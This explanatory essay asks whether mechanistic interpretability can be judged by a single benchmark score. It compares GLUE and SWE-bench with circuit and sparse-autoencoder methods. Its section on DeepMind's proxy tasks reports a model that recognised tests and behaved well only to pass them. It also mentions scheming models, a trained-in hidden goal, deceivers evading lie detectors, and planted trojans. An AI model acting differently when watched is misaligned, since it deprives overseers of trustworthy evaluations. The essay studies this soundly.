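# Can mechanistic interpretability have a benchmark score like those in natural language processing?

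## What a benchmark score is, and what interpretability research produces

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain how a neural network computes its outputs by studying its internal parts. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well, but the people who trained it usually cannot say what procedure those numbers carry out. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), which builds and tests systems for handling text, have a settled way to compare their work. They run every system on the same test and publish one number as its score. Interpretability researchers disagree about whether their field can or should have such a score.

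### The parts of a benchmark

An NLP benchmark has a task, a set of test examples whose correct answers the organisers keep private, a rule for scoring a system's answers, and usually a leaderboard, a public table ranking all entrants. GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, has all of these. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) built its nine English tasks from existing datasets, four of them with private test answers. Entrants run their systems on the test sentences and upload the output, and the GLUE website scores it.

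The score for most tasks is accuracy, the percentage of right answers. Where a task has two metrics, the site averages them. It then averages the nine task scores with equal weight and ranks systems on the leaderboard by the result. The table below shows this calculation for the best system in the 2018 paper, alongside the human scores from *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019).

| Task | What the system must judge | Best system, 2018 | Humans |
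|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical | 33.6 | 66.4 |
| SST-2 | whether a film review is favourable | 90.4 | 97.8 |
| MRPC | whether two news sentences mean the same | 81.2 | 83.6 |
| QQP | whether two Quora questions mean the same | 73.7 | 70.0 |
| STS-B | how similar two sentences are | 73.3 | 92.7 |
| MNLI | whether one sentence follows from another | 74.3 | 92.4 |
| QNLI | whether a sentence answers a question | 79.8 | 91.2 |
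| RTE | whether one sentence follows from another | 58.9 | 93.6 |
| WNLI | what a pronoun refers to | 65.1 | 95.9 |
| **Average** | | **70.0** | **87.1** |

Always giving the more common answer on WNLI is right 65.1% of the time. No system in the paper could beat that, so Wang and colleagues entered 65.1 for all of them. One of the nine scores in each system's average therefore comes from a rule that doesn't depend on the sentences.

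The human figure comes from Nangia and Bowman, who hired crowdworkers, gave them brief instructions and 20 practice examples per task, and took the majority vote of five workers on up to 500 test items. They called the result conservative, with some reason, since linguistics PhD students had scored 4.9 points higher on CoLA in an earlier study. The leading models already beat the workers by a wide margin on the Quora task, but part of that lead came from training on 364,000 labelled pairs, which showed how Quora's labellers judged whether two questions were duplicates. The workers had seen only 20.

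The top GLUE score soon passed the human baseline, rising from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 on 24 May 2019 and 88.4 by early July. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reported these scores and introduced a replacement with eight mostly harder tasks, largely chosen from about thirty proposals. It again weighted the tasks equally, for lack of a fair criterion for doing otherwise. No model passed the human average on SuperGLUE until 29 December 2020, when Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 89.9 against 89.8 (*DeBERTa*, 2020).

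Such a score is still valuable. The right answers exist before anyone runs a system, so the system's builder cannot adjust them to suit the result, and anyone with the system and the test can repeat the measurement. If two groups disagree about whose model is better at spotting paraphrases, they can at least find out in an afternoon which one scores higher on the test.

### Where the scores go wrong

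People who build benchmarks have been among their harsher critics. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, noted that models with near-perfect scores still failed simple cases of the skills being tested. They set out four criteria that benchmarks should meet, and believed that no existing benchmark for a difficult, broad language task met them all.

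Their first criterion is validity, meaning that a higher score should be strong evidence of greater skill at the task. They concede that this can't be proved in general, because a task is an abstract ability and a benchmark is one dataset with one metric. The second criterion is reliable annotation. Most American speakers would say that "Ed ate a burrito" does not imply "Ed ate a sandwich", but some regulators have counted a burrito as a sandwich. If a test contains many such items, a model can learn the typical labeller's habits from the training data and outscore any individual person without understanding more. The third criterion is statistical power. Going from 80% to 81% accuracy removes one error in twenty, which a few thousand test examples are enough to detect. Going from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of errors, but detecting it takes roughly a hundred times as much data. The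 last criterion is that a benchmark should not reward a system for reproducing harmful social biases.

Even if every candidate task is sound, a benchmark's designers must still choose which ones to include. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, recomputed the average SuperGLUE scores of more than 55 models on subsets of the eight tasks. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight tasks, and six different models come first depending on the choice. Rankings of the top three disagree across almost 60 of the 70 choices. On the Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that read long inputs, the overall winner comes first on none of the five individual tasks they list. They also point out that seven of GLUE's tasks involve comparing two texts, which favours architectures with a built-in mechanism for comparison. A different, equally reasonable selection of tasks might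 have led researchers to pursue different models.

The averaging rule can matter too, but in one apparent example the ranking again changes because of the choice of tasks. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) re-ranks leaderboards by the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, so one bad score lowers the result more than it would lower an ordinary average. On SuperGLUE, this puts humans ahead of DeBERTa, 88.7 to 87.6, while the official ordinary average puts DeBERTa ahead, 90.3 to 89.8. But the per-task scores show that the paper's geometric means include two diagnostic test sets that the official average omits, and DeBERTa does worse than humans on both. On the official eight tasks alone, the geometric mean still puts DeBERTa ahead, by about 89.9 to 89.1.

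The recent case is SWE-bench, a coding benchmark built from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. A model is given the report and the code, writes a fix, and passes if the fix passes hidden tests. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers select 500 sound problems, released as SWE-bench Verified, and developers widely adopted the score. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, in which engineers examined 138 problems that one of the company's models did not reliably solve and found material faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions, so a correct fix fails unless it happens to use the same name. The audit covered only difficult problems, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the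 500, and the leading score is 80.9%, so faulty tests may account for much of the remaining fifth. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it probed could reproduce reference fixes or details of the problem text from memory.

OpenAI told developers to move to a successor, SWE-bench Pro. Later in 2026 it withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, having judged about 30% of the 731 public tasks broken. Frontier models had by then reached a pass rate of 80.3%, so they must have been passing some of the broken tasks. This was possible because some of the tests accepted incomplete fixes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. An independent audit,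 *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, gives a lower figure of 15 to 24%, but it counts only cases that a model cannot solve at all.

These faults reflect badly on benchmarks, but the auditors could find them because they had something definite to inspect. They could compare a bug report with its test and see that the two did not match.

### What interpretability researchers produce

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, tiny by present standards. Given some text, it computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the sensible continuation is "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets 79.7% of such sentences right. As with GLUE, marking is trivial because the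 correct answer is known. Interpretability researchers want to know how the network gets to "Mary", and there is no known correct explanation to mark their answers against.

Researchers have complete access to the network's arithmetic. At each layer, GPT-2 small computes a list of 768 numbers, called an **activation**, for every token. The activations must somewhere contain the information that John has appeared twice. A property of the input that the network represents in this way is a **feature**. Looking for features in single neurons, one number at a time, mostly fails because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. This works as long as few features are present at once.

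A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is a tool for finding those directions. It is a small network, separate from the one under study, that takes in an activation and rebuilds it as a sum of a few directions, called **latents**, from a large learned dictionary. It is trained to rebuild the activation closely while using few latents at a time. A researcher then reads texts on which a given latent is active and proposes a description. A latent that is active on the second "John", and on second mentions of other names, might get the label "repeated name". Training doesn't check whether that label is right or whether GPT-2 small uses the direction. There is a more basic obstacle to checking a dictionary against the true list of features. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by researchers from across the field, that the field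 has no satisfactory formal definition of a feature.

Features describe what the network represents. A **circuit** is the subset of its components and connections that carries out a particular task. Researchers find circuits by changing parts of the network and observing the effect on its output. In an **ablation**, they replace a component's activation with zero, or with its average over many other sentences, and see whether the probability of "Mary" falls relative to "John". In an **interchange intervention**, which is more targeted, they run the model on a second sentence, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", and copy one component's activation from that run into the run on the original sentence. If the output shifts towards "John", the component carries information about who is giving.

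Using methods of this sort, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained the Mary-and-John behaviour with a circuit of 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. They sorted the heads into seven classes. For instance, "name-mover" heads copy a name to the output, and "S-inhibition" heads keep the repeated name, the subject of the second clause, from being copied. Wang and colleagues then measured the circuit's faithfulness (whether it alone reproduces what the full model does), completeness (whether it includes all the parts the model uses for the task) and minimality (whether every part is needed). The results supported the explanation but also revealed gaps in it.

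### What there is to score

A call for "an interpretability benchmark" could therefore mean several different things. One is a benchmark that scores a method, such as a program that searches for circuits automatically, by how often it finds the right circuit across many networks. This is closest to what GLUE does, but it requires knowing the right circuit beforehand, and nobody knows that for a network produced by ordinary training.

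A single explanation is easier to test. To check the claim that those 26 heads produce "Mary", one can ablate everything else and see whether "Mary" is still the network's top prediction. This does test the explanation, but only against the network's behaviour, so two different accounts of the inner workings could both pass.

The dictionary that an SAE has learned seems even easier to score, but the scores are proxy metrics. Anyone can compute how closely a dictionary reconstructs activations and how many latents it uses per token, and rank dictionaries accordingly. Researchers measure these quantities in place of what they care about, which is whether a person can make sense of the latents and whether the network relies on them. Sharkey and colleagues doubt that sparsity is a good proxy for interpretability, and suggest that there may be no adequate proxy.

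Another question is how well anyone understands a whole model. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach another practical goal, such as controlling it. GLUE needed only nine tasks because its organisers could choose them, but no fixed list of tasks covers arbitrary inputs. The 26 heads, perhaps the best-known circuit in the field, account for one sentence pattern in one very small model.

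## The argument over scoring interpretability with one number

Researchers were arguing about how to judge interpretability work before anyone had traced the Mary-and-John circuit. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), who were studying the image classifier InceptionV1 at OpenAI, compared their field to the sciences without a paradigm described by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. They wrote that interpretability researchers didn't agree on what to study, which methods to use or how to tell a good result from a bad one. Some, especially those trained in deep learning, wanted a benchmark to measure how effective an interpretability method is. Others, who came from human-computer interaction, wanted user studies, which test explanations on people.

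Olah and colleagues proposed to follow natural science instead, studying a network somewhat as a biologist studies an organism and making claims about it that an experiment could refute. Interesting claims about a whole network are hard to state precisely, so the researchers limited theirs to small circuits. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections.

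Their best-developed example is a family of neurons they call curve detectors. They generated images to excite one of these neurons as strongly as possible, and got curves. The photographs that excited it most contained curves at the expected angle. Artificial drawings of curves also excited it, while straight lines and sharp corners had little effect. When they rotated a picture, the neuron gradually stopped responding and the detector for the next angle began to respond. They could see from the incoming weights how a curve was assembled from simpler curve and line detectors, and the later neurons that used the output detected circles and other curved things. Finally, they set all the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, using only their understanding of the original, and it behaved much like the original.

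Nobody combined these seven results into a score, but any of them could have contradicted the explanation. The same sort of investigation showed that no single description fits another neuron in InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues accept that their evidence does not rule out some rare stimulus that excites a curve detector for another reason, and that a claim about a circuit is much narrower than a claim about a model. They hoped that researchers could eventually break statements about a whole model down into statements about its circuits.

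### Why Olah and Jermyn distrust summary statistics

Chris Olah made the case against scores at greater length four years later in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), written with his Anthropic colleague Adam Jermyn. They argue from the history of science that young fields tend to begin with what people notice and only later move to what they can count. Biologists had to discover cells before doctors could count white blood cells. Most researchers train in mature fields, where they learn to trust the standard measurements. Olah and Jermyn think this training gives interpretability researchers the wrong instincts, because researchers haven't yet settled whether "feature" is the right concept for their field.

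They illustrate the danger with Anscombe's quartet, four datasets that the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973. Each contains eleven pairs of numbers, x and y.

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of x | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Mean of y | 7.50 | 7.50 | 7.50 | 7.50 |
| Correlation | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.816 |
| Best-fitting line | y = 3 + 0.5x | y = 3 + 0.5x | y = 3 + 0.5x | y = 3 + 0.5x |
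| Shape on a plot | loose upward scatter | smooth arch | straight line, one stray point | vertical column, one distant point |

The line describes the first dataset fairly well. In the second, y peaks near x = 11 and then falls. At x = 20 the line predicts 13, whereas the curve, if it continued, would have fallen to about −1. In the third, ten points lie almost exactly on a shallower line, and one stray point at x = 13 pulls the fitted line upwards. In the fourth, ten points have x = 8, so they carry no information about how y changes with x, and the slope of 0.5 comes entirely from the eleventh point, at x = 19. These differences are visible in a plot but not in the summary statistics.

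Olah and Jermyn conclude that reducing high-dimensional data to a single number always hides most of what is there. Eleven points in two dimensions are enough to show this, and a network's activations have far more dimensions. They criticize a pattern in interpretability papers where researchers define a metric, claim that it corresponds to some property of interest, and then measure it very carefully, with error bars. The weak point is whether the metric tracks the property at all, which careful measurement doesn't settle. They say this has misled them too, when a new training penalty for sparse autoencoders looked promising by the statistics until they inspected the features.

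Opponents of a single score also argue that interpretability researchers are still looking for the right hypotheses, and that one number carries too little information to suggest any. A physicist can design one measurement to decide between general relativity and a rival theory of gravity because both theories make definite predictions. But in the 1800s, no measurement for choosing among the existing explanations of why the Sun shines would have supplied the right one, which involved nuclear physics that nobody had thought of yet.

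Scaling laws, an example Olah and Jermyn admire, complicate this argument. These are the clean lines that appear when researchers plot the performance of many neural networks on logarithmic axes. Each point on such a plot is a summary statistic, a network's average error. So summary statistics can suggest a new idea when someone looks at the pattern many of them form. The argument still applies to a leaderboard that shows only which method has the highest average.

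Olah and Jermyn give two reasons why single numbers are popular despite their risks in a young field. First, the line plots and tables used throughout science need one number per point, and showing anything richer requires purpose-built software, much as early chemists needed to make their own glassware. Second, numbers are easy to defend. People generally agree that a researcher who presents results in a standard format is at least doing science, even if the number doesn't mean what everyone thinks.

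Olah and Jermyn propose a standard they call the **signal of structure** in place of statistical significance. An observation meets it if it contains a pattern too detailed to have been produced by chance or by the instrument. The pattern must then come from the thing under study, even if no one understands it yet. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells, published in the 1660s, didn't need a control group because distortion from a lens couldn't have produced rows of little chambers. Olah and Jermyn see the same quality in the weights connecting InceptionV1's curve detectors, which form an elaborate, orderly pattern. They argue that observations like these survive even cherry-picking, since Hooke's cells would be real even if he had looked at hundreds of dull specimens first.

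This is a reasonable standard for deciding that something is there, but it helps much less with deciding what it is, which is what interpretability researchers usually disagree about. Two researchers could agree that a pattern of weights is not accidental and still give incompatible accounts of what it computes. They would then need a prediction on which the accounts differ, as *Zoom In* recommended.

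### The case for testing methods on useful tasks

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, starts from the same difficulty, that nobody has the correct explanation to compare with, but reaches a very different conclusion. He takes what he calls an engineer's view, that an interpretation is good to the extent that it is useful. The two sides disagree, for example, about the evidence needed to interpret a neuron that seems to detect dogs. Olah and colleagues generated images that excite such a neuron and collected the photographs that excite it most, and they considered those two kinds of evidence together "already quite a strong argument". Casper says that a researcher with much the same observations would have only a hypothesis. He is satisfied once the researcher ablates the neuron and shows how that affects the network.

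Casper objects that researchers who rely on intuition treat hypotheses as conclusions. He also worries that if they keep the methods whose output looks sensible to them, they will end up with methods suited to simple mechanisms and demonstrated on their best examples. People who want to find a hidden fault in a model need methods that work on hard cases and on average. Casper doesn't value numbers for their own sake either. He considers it a common mistake to grade a tool by the quantity it was trained to optimise, and he faults some of his own earlier work for relying on proxy measures alone. He also thinks that a researcher who invents a new evaluation for each paper can pick one that makes the method look good.

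He and his colleagues built a test of the kind he recommends by planting twelve trojans in image-classifying networks. A trojan is a deliberate fault that makes a network give a wrong answer whenever a particular trigger appears in the picture. People then looked at images that nine interpretability methods had produced from the networks and tried to identify each trigger in a multiple-choice question. Several methods helped very little, and even the relatively good ones led people to the right trigger less than half the time on average. The best results came from using all nine together. These are useful findings that inspecting the images alone would not have revealed. However, the test has known answers only because Casper's team planted the faults, and a method could be good at exposing planted triggers without helping anyone understand the rest of the network.

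The other main argument for a shared score is speed. When every new idea for a language model is tested on the same benchmark, researchers can reject bad ideas quickly and without much debate. The researcher Zach Furman gives perhaps the clearest account of this advantage, though he doesn't conclude that interpretability should have a leaderboard. He observes that researchers who build models can get away with weak statistics and hasty experiments because a benchmark score will eventually expose their mistakes. Interpretability has no comparable score for how well researchers understand a network's inner workings, so those who bring over the same habits lose that safeguard.

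Furman points to an experiment in which scientists applied standard neuroscience methods to the 6502, a microprocessor whose workings are completely known. They removed parts, measured what the remaining ones responded to, and looked for simpler patterns in the activity. The results looked plausible but entirely failed to explain how the chip works. Furman would like interpretability researchers to make more use of systems like this, whose workings they already know. But he doubts that a score on such systems could ever deserve as much trust as people place in a language-model benchmark, because a network built to contain a known mechanism may not resemble one that learned its own. In the meantime, he wants researchers to design their own safeguards and to ask before they publish how they might be fooling themselves and what test would show it.

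He lists SWE-bench among the trustworthy scores, but its faulty tests suggest that the contrast is less sharp than he makes it. Still, engineers could find those faults by inspecting the tests, while nobody can check by inspection whether a network's inner workings make sense.

### Google DeepMind's proxy tasks and their critics

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes what the team does instead, and names Casper among those who had already argued for a similar approach. Each project has a "North Star", a real goal for making advanced AI safe, such as catching a model scheming against its developers. Since nobody can study future models, the team looks for a **proxy task**, an objective task on present models that shows whether the research is getting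 closer to the goal. A task is suitable only if success on it would persuade the researchers that they had made progress.

The team's own earlier work on sparse autoencoders fails this test. The team spent much of 2024 reducing reconstruction error at a given sparsity, but in hindsight it could not say what a lower error meant if the error was still above zero. It learned far more from trying the autoencoders on practical tasks, and they did poorly on several of them.

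DeepMind's team takes its favourite example of a good task from the AI company Anthropic. Before releasing its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that misaligned behaviour on its existing tests had fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic identified a direction in the model's activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it, after which the model misbehaved roughly 8% of the time. DeepMind's team considers this a measurable success for research on model internals. It also notes that the direction might carry concepts related to misalignment, so that subtracting it caused the misbehaviour rather than uncovering it. The team thinks this is unlikely here, but the 8% figure alone can't rule it out.

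A proxy task can also test understanding. In one experiment, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and challenged colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it. Even a prediction such as "if I change this component, the output will change in that way" counts as a proxy task under DeepMind's definition. The pragmatic position is therefore close to that of *Zoom In*, where the standard test of a circuit was to predict the effect of editing its weights. On both views, an explanation that predicts nothing fails. They differ mainly over whether a correct prediction about a curve detector is valuable if it has no practical use.

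DeepMind's team is not asking for a leaderboard either. It warns that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching models that write "I should lie now" and still miss a model that deceives strategically. The team says a proxy task is "not some benchmark to blindly optimise" and that researchers should replace it once it no longer tracks the goal. GLUE's organisers could not have worked this way, because scores are comparable across laboratories and years only if the test stays the same.

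Lindsey is warier of such tasks. DeepMind's team says his group starts with an interesting question and tries whatever seems promising until it understands what is going on. He finds objective tasks useful for checking a finding, but not much help in making one. The team considers his group unusually successful at this and doubts that most researchers could do the same.

Other critics think the tasks will crowd out the science. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, commented under the post that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for how they will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. DeepMind's team agrees that some people should do open-ended research, but believes too many already prefer it.

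*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, distinguishes between judging a project by whether researchers learned something about the model and judging it by whether they improved some practical measure. A project can in principle do well on either, but the post argues that researchers end up relying on the practical measure because it is easier to read. Work on a model's internals takes more effort than prompting the model, yet it has to beat prompting on the same measure, so the projects that continue may not be the ones that explained most. The post offers little evidence that this has happened across the field. Its main example is an Anthropic method that trains a language model to translate activations into plain English. The descriptions might be useful, but Anthropic itself warns that they could include structure that isn't in the activation. DeepMind's team cut back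 its work on sparse autoencoders largely because of practical results, as the post would predict, but it still credits the autoencoders with discoveries about what models represent.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao of OpenAI responds to people who had given up on fully understanding models. He argues that researchers can measure progress towards full understanding without defining it exactly, just as people measure how capable models are without a precise definition of artificial general intelligence. To test explanations of features, he would replace a model's activations with the values that someone would predict from the written explanations, and check whether the model still performs well. To test an explanation of a circuit, he would make substitutions that shouldn't matter if the explanation is right, and check whether performance drops.

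These tests are demanding, and Gao reports that every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strongest metrics he and others can think of. Such metrics can't rank methods, so the field uses weaker ones. He sees this as an incentive problem, because few researchers want to publish a less impressive-looking result on a harder metric. But he also sees progress. The Mary-and-John circuit has 26 heads with 64 channels each, whereas his team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, under a somewhat stricter ablation test. He acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because his team trained new models designed to have simple circuits instead of analysing an existing one.

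A commenter under Gao's post doubted that full understanding is attainable. Answering even one question about a model with certainty would require accounting for the whole network, because something elsewhere in it could invalidate the answer. This is a serious objection to the goal of full understanding, but people can still use Gao's tests to compare two partial explanations.

### Too many dimensions, or no agreed target?

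Olah and Jermyn's argument relies heavily on dimension, but a language model's behaviour is high-dimensional too. The model produces a different set of probabilities for every possible text, and GLUE reduced all of that to a single number, which people found informative for a while. Accuracy hides most of what a model does, but it could still be useful because everyone had agreed beforehand which answers were right and that getting them right was what mattered.

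Anscombe's quartet supports the same reading. Suppose x is the week, y is the rainfall, and someone only wants to know how much water fell in the tank over eleven weeks. Multiplying the mean of 7.50 by eleven gives about 82.5, which is correct for all four datasets despite their different shapes. The statistics mislead only someone who wants to know how y depends on x and takes the fitted line as the answer. The summary is harmless in the first case because the person chose the question before summarising the data.

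The lack of an agreed target is therefore a bigger obstacle to a single score than the number of dimensions. The number of dimensions matters indirectly, because it leaves many things one could measure, and the reasons for choosing any one of them are weak until people agree on what understanding consists of. The MIB paper, which introduces a benchmark for methods that locate causes inside models, acknowledges that any benchmark is a claim about what matters. A single number can work well when a question about a network's internals is narrow enough for everyone to accept the same answer, as with Casper's trojans.

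Language benchmarks have the same problem when they are used to answer interpretability questions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that a test score can't reliably distinguish a model that has memorised the answers from one that has learned the skill. It cites evidence that popular training collections contain over half of QNLI, one of GLUE's nine tasks. Two models with the same accuracy on QNLI may therefore have reached their answers in different ways. The score is an adequate measure of how often they were right, but it doesn't show how they did it, which interpretability researchers routinely want to know.

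### How pictures mislead

Judging interpretability results by eye is still unsafe. Olah and Jermyn themselves say it is "exceedingly easy" to fool oneself with qualitative research. The best-known example in the field is the saliency map, a picture that highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. A good one looks convincing. If the network labels an image "bird", the map highlights the bird's outline.

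In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the network they are meant to explain. They changed the network, for instance by replacing its trained weights with random ones, and checked whether the maps changed too. For some popular methods, the maps hardly changed. Those maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects by marking sharp transitions in an image and uses no trained network. They concluded that looking at the maps is not enough to tell a method that explains the network from one that merely processes the image.

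Olah and Jermyn account for this case in their standard. A saliency map has plenty of structure, but most of it may have come from the photograph, so it isn't evidence of structure in the network. Before relying on a striking pattern, a researcher has to rule out every other source. This is sensible, but the method loses some of its independence. Finding out where the structure in a saliency map came from took a controlled experiment, in which somebody scrambled a network and compared the results.

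Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the image tasks used in the original tests confounded the results. If a picture shows a white digit on a black background, for example, there is little besides the digit for any map to highlight, whether the network is trained or scrambled. Using simple tasks they designed, they showed that some of the original conclusions may reflect the choice of task more than a defect in the methods. They don't claim that this makes the maps reliable, and they consider evaluating saliency maps by anything better than ad hoc inspection an unsolved problem.

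### Reporting several measures

Recent proposals mostly try to make interpretability more rigorous without reducing it to one score. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) evaluates methods by whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible, and predictive of what a model will do. It rates four common families of methods, and none meets all three criteria. Sparse autoencoders, for example, fail on reproducibility and get a "maybe" on the other two.

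Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey of the field, recommend reporting five properties together:

- faithfulness of attribution, or whether the components that a method calls important have the predicted effect when someone changes them
- completeness, or how much of the behaviour the explanation covers
- stability when researchers repeat the work with a different random start or slightly different inputs
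- causal validity, which they test by ablations and interchange interventions
- human interpretability, or whether the explanation helps people.

The last of these turns the 2020 user study into a score. Researchers measure how often people correctly predict a model's behaviour with the explanation, then subtract how often they do so without it. An explanation that sounds good but doesn't improve people's predictions scores zero.

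Some of the other measures depend on choices that the formula leaves open. Part of causal validity is specificity, which measures whether changing a component affects the target behaviour without affecting others. Barez and colleagues divide the effect on the target by the total effect on the target and a set of control behaviours. Suppose that ablating a component lowers performance on the target by 40 points and on each of two controls by 5. Its specificity is then 40 out of 50, or 0.8. With only one of those controls, the same component would score 40 out of 45, or about 0.89. SuperGLUE has a larger version of this problem, because the choice of tasks could change the winner.

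Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics are not the only correct ones, that the thresholds for success may have no theoretical basis, and that the full set of tests could require too many resources for large studies. Five numbers also don't produce a ranking by themselves. If one method is more stable and another has better causal support, anyone ranking them must decide how much each property counts.

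*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) would begin by standardising the format of claims. Every laboratory would list the components and connections involved, the interventions performed and the outcomes measured, using the same terms and files that a program could read and check. Readers could then compare two claims about the same behaviour without a leaderboard. The paper answers the objection that some interpretability tasks resist objective assessment by arguing that shared guidelines need not define every assessment, so long as most studies follow good practice. For experiments that steer a model's behaviour, for instance, it would require tests that represent real use, such as coding, but would set no universal threshold for steering "well". Researchers would still have to agree on which tests represent real use.

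## Reconstruction error at a fixed sparsity

Researchers settled, at least for a while, on a common score for sparse autoencoders. It measures how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs a network's activations when only a limited number of latents can be active at once. DeepMind's team later came to doubt this score.

### What the autoencoder is trained to do

The autoencoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of numbers h, with one entry per latent, and then turns h back into an approximation of x, written x̂. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for autoencoders, give the standard form, which in slightly simplified notation is:

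h = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dh + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

Training determines the encoder matrix E, the decoder matrix D, and the constants b and c. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each latent is either inactive or active with a positive strength. Each column of D is one latent's direction. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active latents' directions, each multiplied by its latent's strength, plus the constant c.

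The first term of the loss is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second, called the L1 penalty, adds up the strengths of all the latents and multiplies the total by a number λ that the researcher chooses. This pushes the strengths towards zero. Researchers would rather penalise the number of active latents, but that number changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. They also fix the length of every column of D at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving the strengths and doubling the lengths of the columns.

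### Three measurements

After training, researchers measure sparsity by **L0**, the average number of latents active on one token. They measure accuracy by the **mean squared error**, the average of ‖x − x̂‖² over many tokens. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) divides this error by the error from always guessing the average activation. A result of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 1 means it is no better than the guess. Other papers subtract that ratio from 1 and call the result the fraction of variance explained.

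The squared error treats all directions alike, although the network may depend on some much more than others. Researchers therefore also run the language model with x̂ in place of x and see how well it still predicts text. The model's cross-entropy loss is low when it gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. Call this loss Horig for the unaltered model, H* with the reconstruction in place, and H0 when zeros replace the activation. Then

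**loss recovered** = (H* − H0) / (Horig − H0)

Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 normally, 12.0 after zero ablation and 3.3 with the reconstruction. The loss recovered is (3.3 − 12.0) / (3.0 − 12.0), or about 0.967. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the increase of 0.3 means that the model now gives the right token about 26% less probability, on a geometric average. The score is still high because zero ablation cuts that probability by a factor of about 8,000, and almost any reconstruction does better. With a milder ablation that raised the loss only to 6.0, the same reconstruction would score 0.9.

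Gao and colleagues found the same problem in a real model. They trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and it recovered 98.2% of the loss by this formula. But when the reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. They prefer to report the second figure, which shows the drop in performance much more clearly.

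### Why researchers compare curves

An autoencoder can nearly always reduce its error by using more latents per token. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders of one design on a layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. The autoencoders explained 86.2% of the variance with 32 latents active per token, 89.2% with 64, and 90.2% with 80. Since the design was the same, the improvement came from the extra active latents.

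To compare two designs, researchers therefore train each at several levels of sparsity, by varying λ or an equivalent setting, and plot a curve of error against L0 for each design. A design with lower error at every L0 is better by this measure, but if the curves cross, the better design depends on how sparse the autoencoder needs to be. Karvonen and colleagues recommend covering at least the range from 20 to 200 active latents, partly because the result of a single comparison could be noise.

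The dictionaries should also be the same size, unless the researcher has a reason to allow for a difference. A larger dictionary offers more directions to choose from, so it can reach a lower error with the same number of active latents. For this reason, Gao and colleagues consider it unfair to compare error across dictionary sizes.

### The designs that won on this measure

Three designs from 2024 did well on these curves, and all of them deal with a side effect of the L1 penalty called shrinkage. Suppose an activation consists of a single latent's direction at strength 1, and λ is also 1. If the autoencoder gives that latent strength f, the loss is (1 − f)² + f. The loss is 1 when f is 1, where the reconstruction is perfect, but it reaches its minimum of 0.75 when f is 0.5. Training therefore gives the latent half its true strength.

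*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) splits the encoder into one part that determines which latents are active and another that sets their strengths. The sparsity penalty applies only to the first part. The Gated autoencoders needed about half as many active latents as standard ones for a comparable reconstruction, even though the researchers gave the standard ones 50% more latents in total to offset the extra compute used to train the Gated ones.

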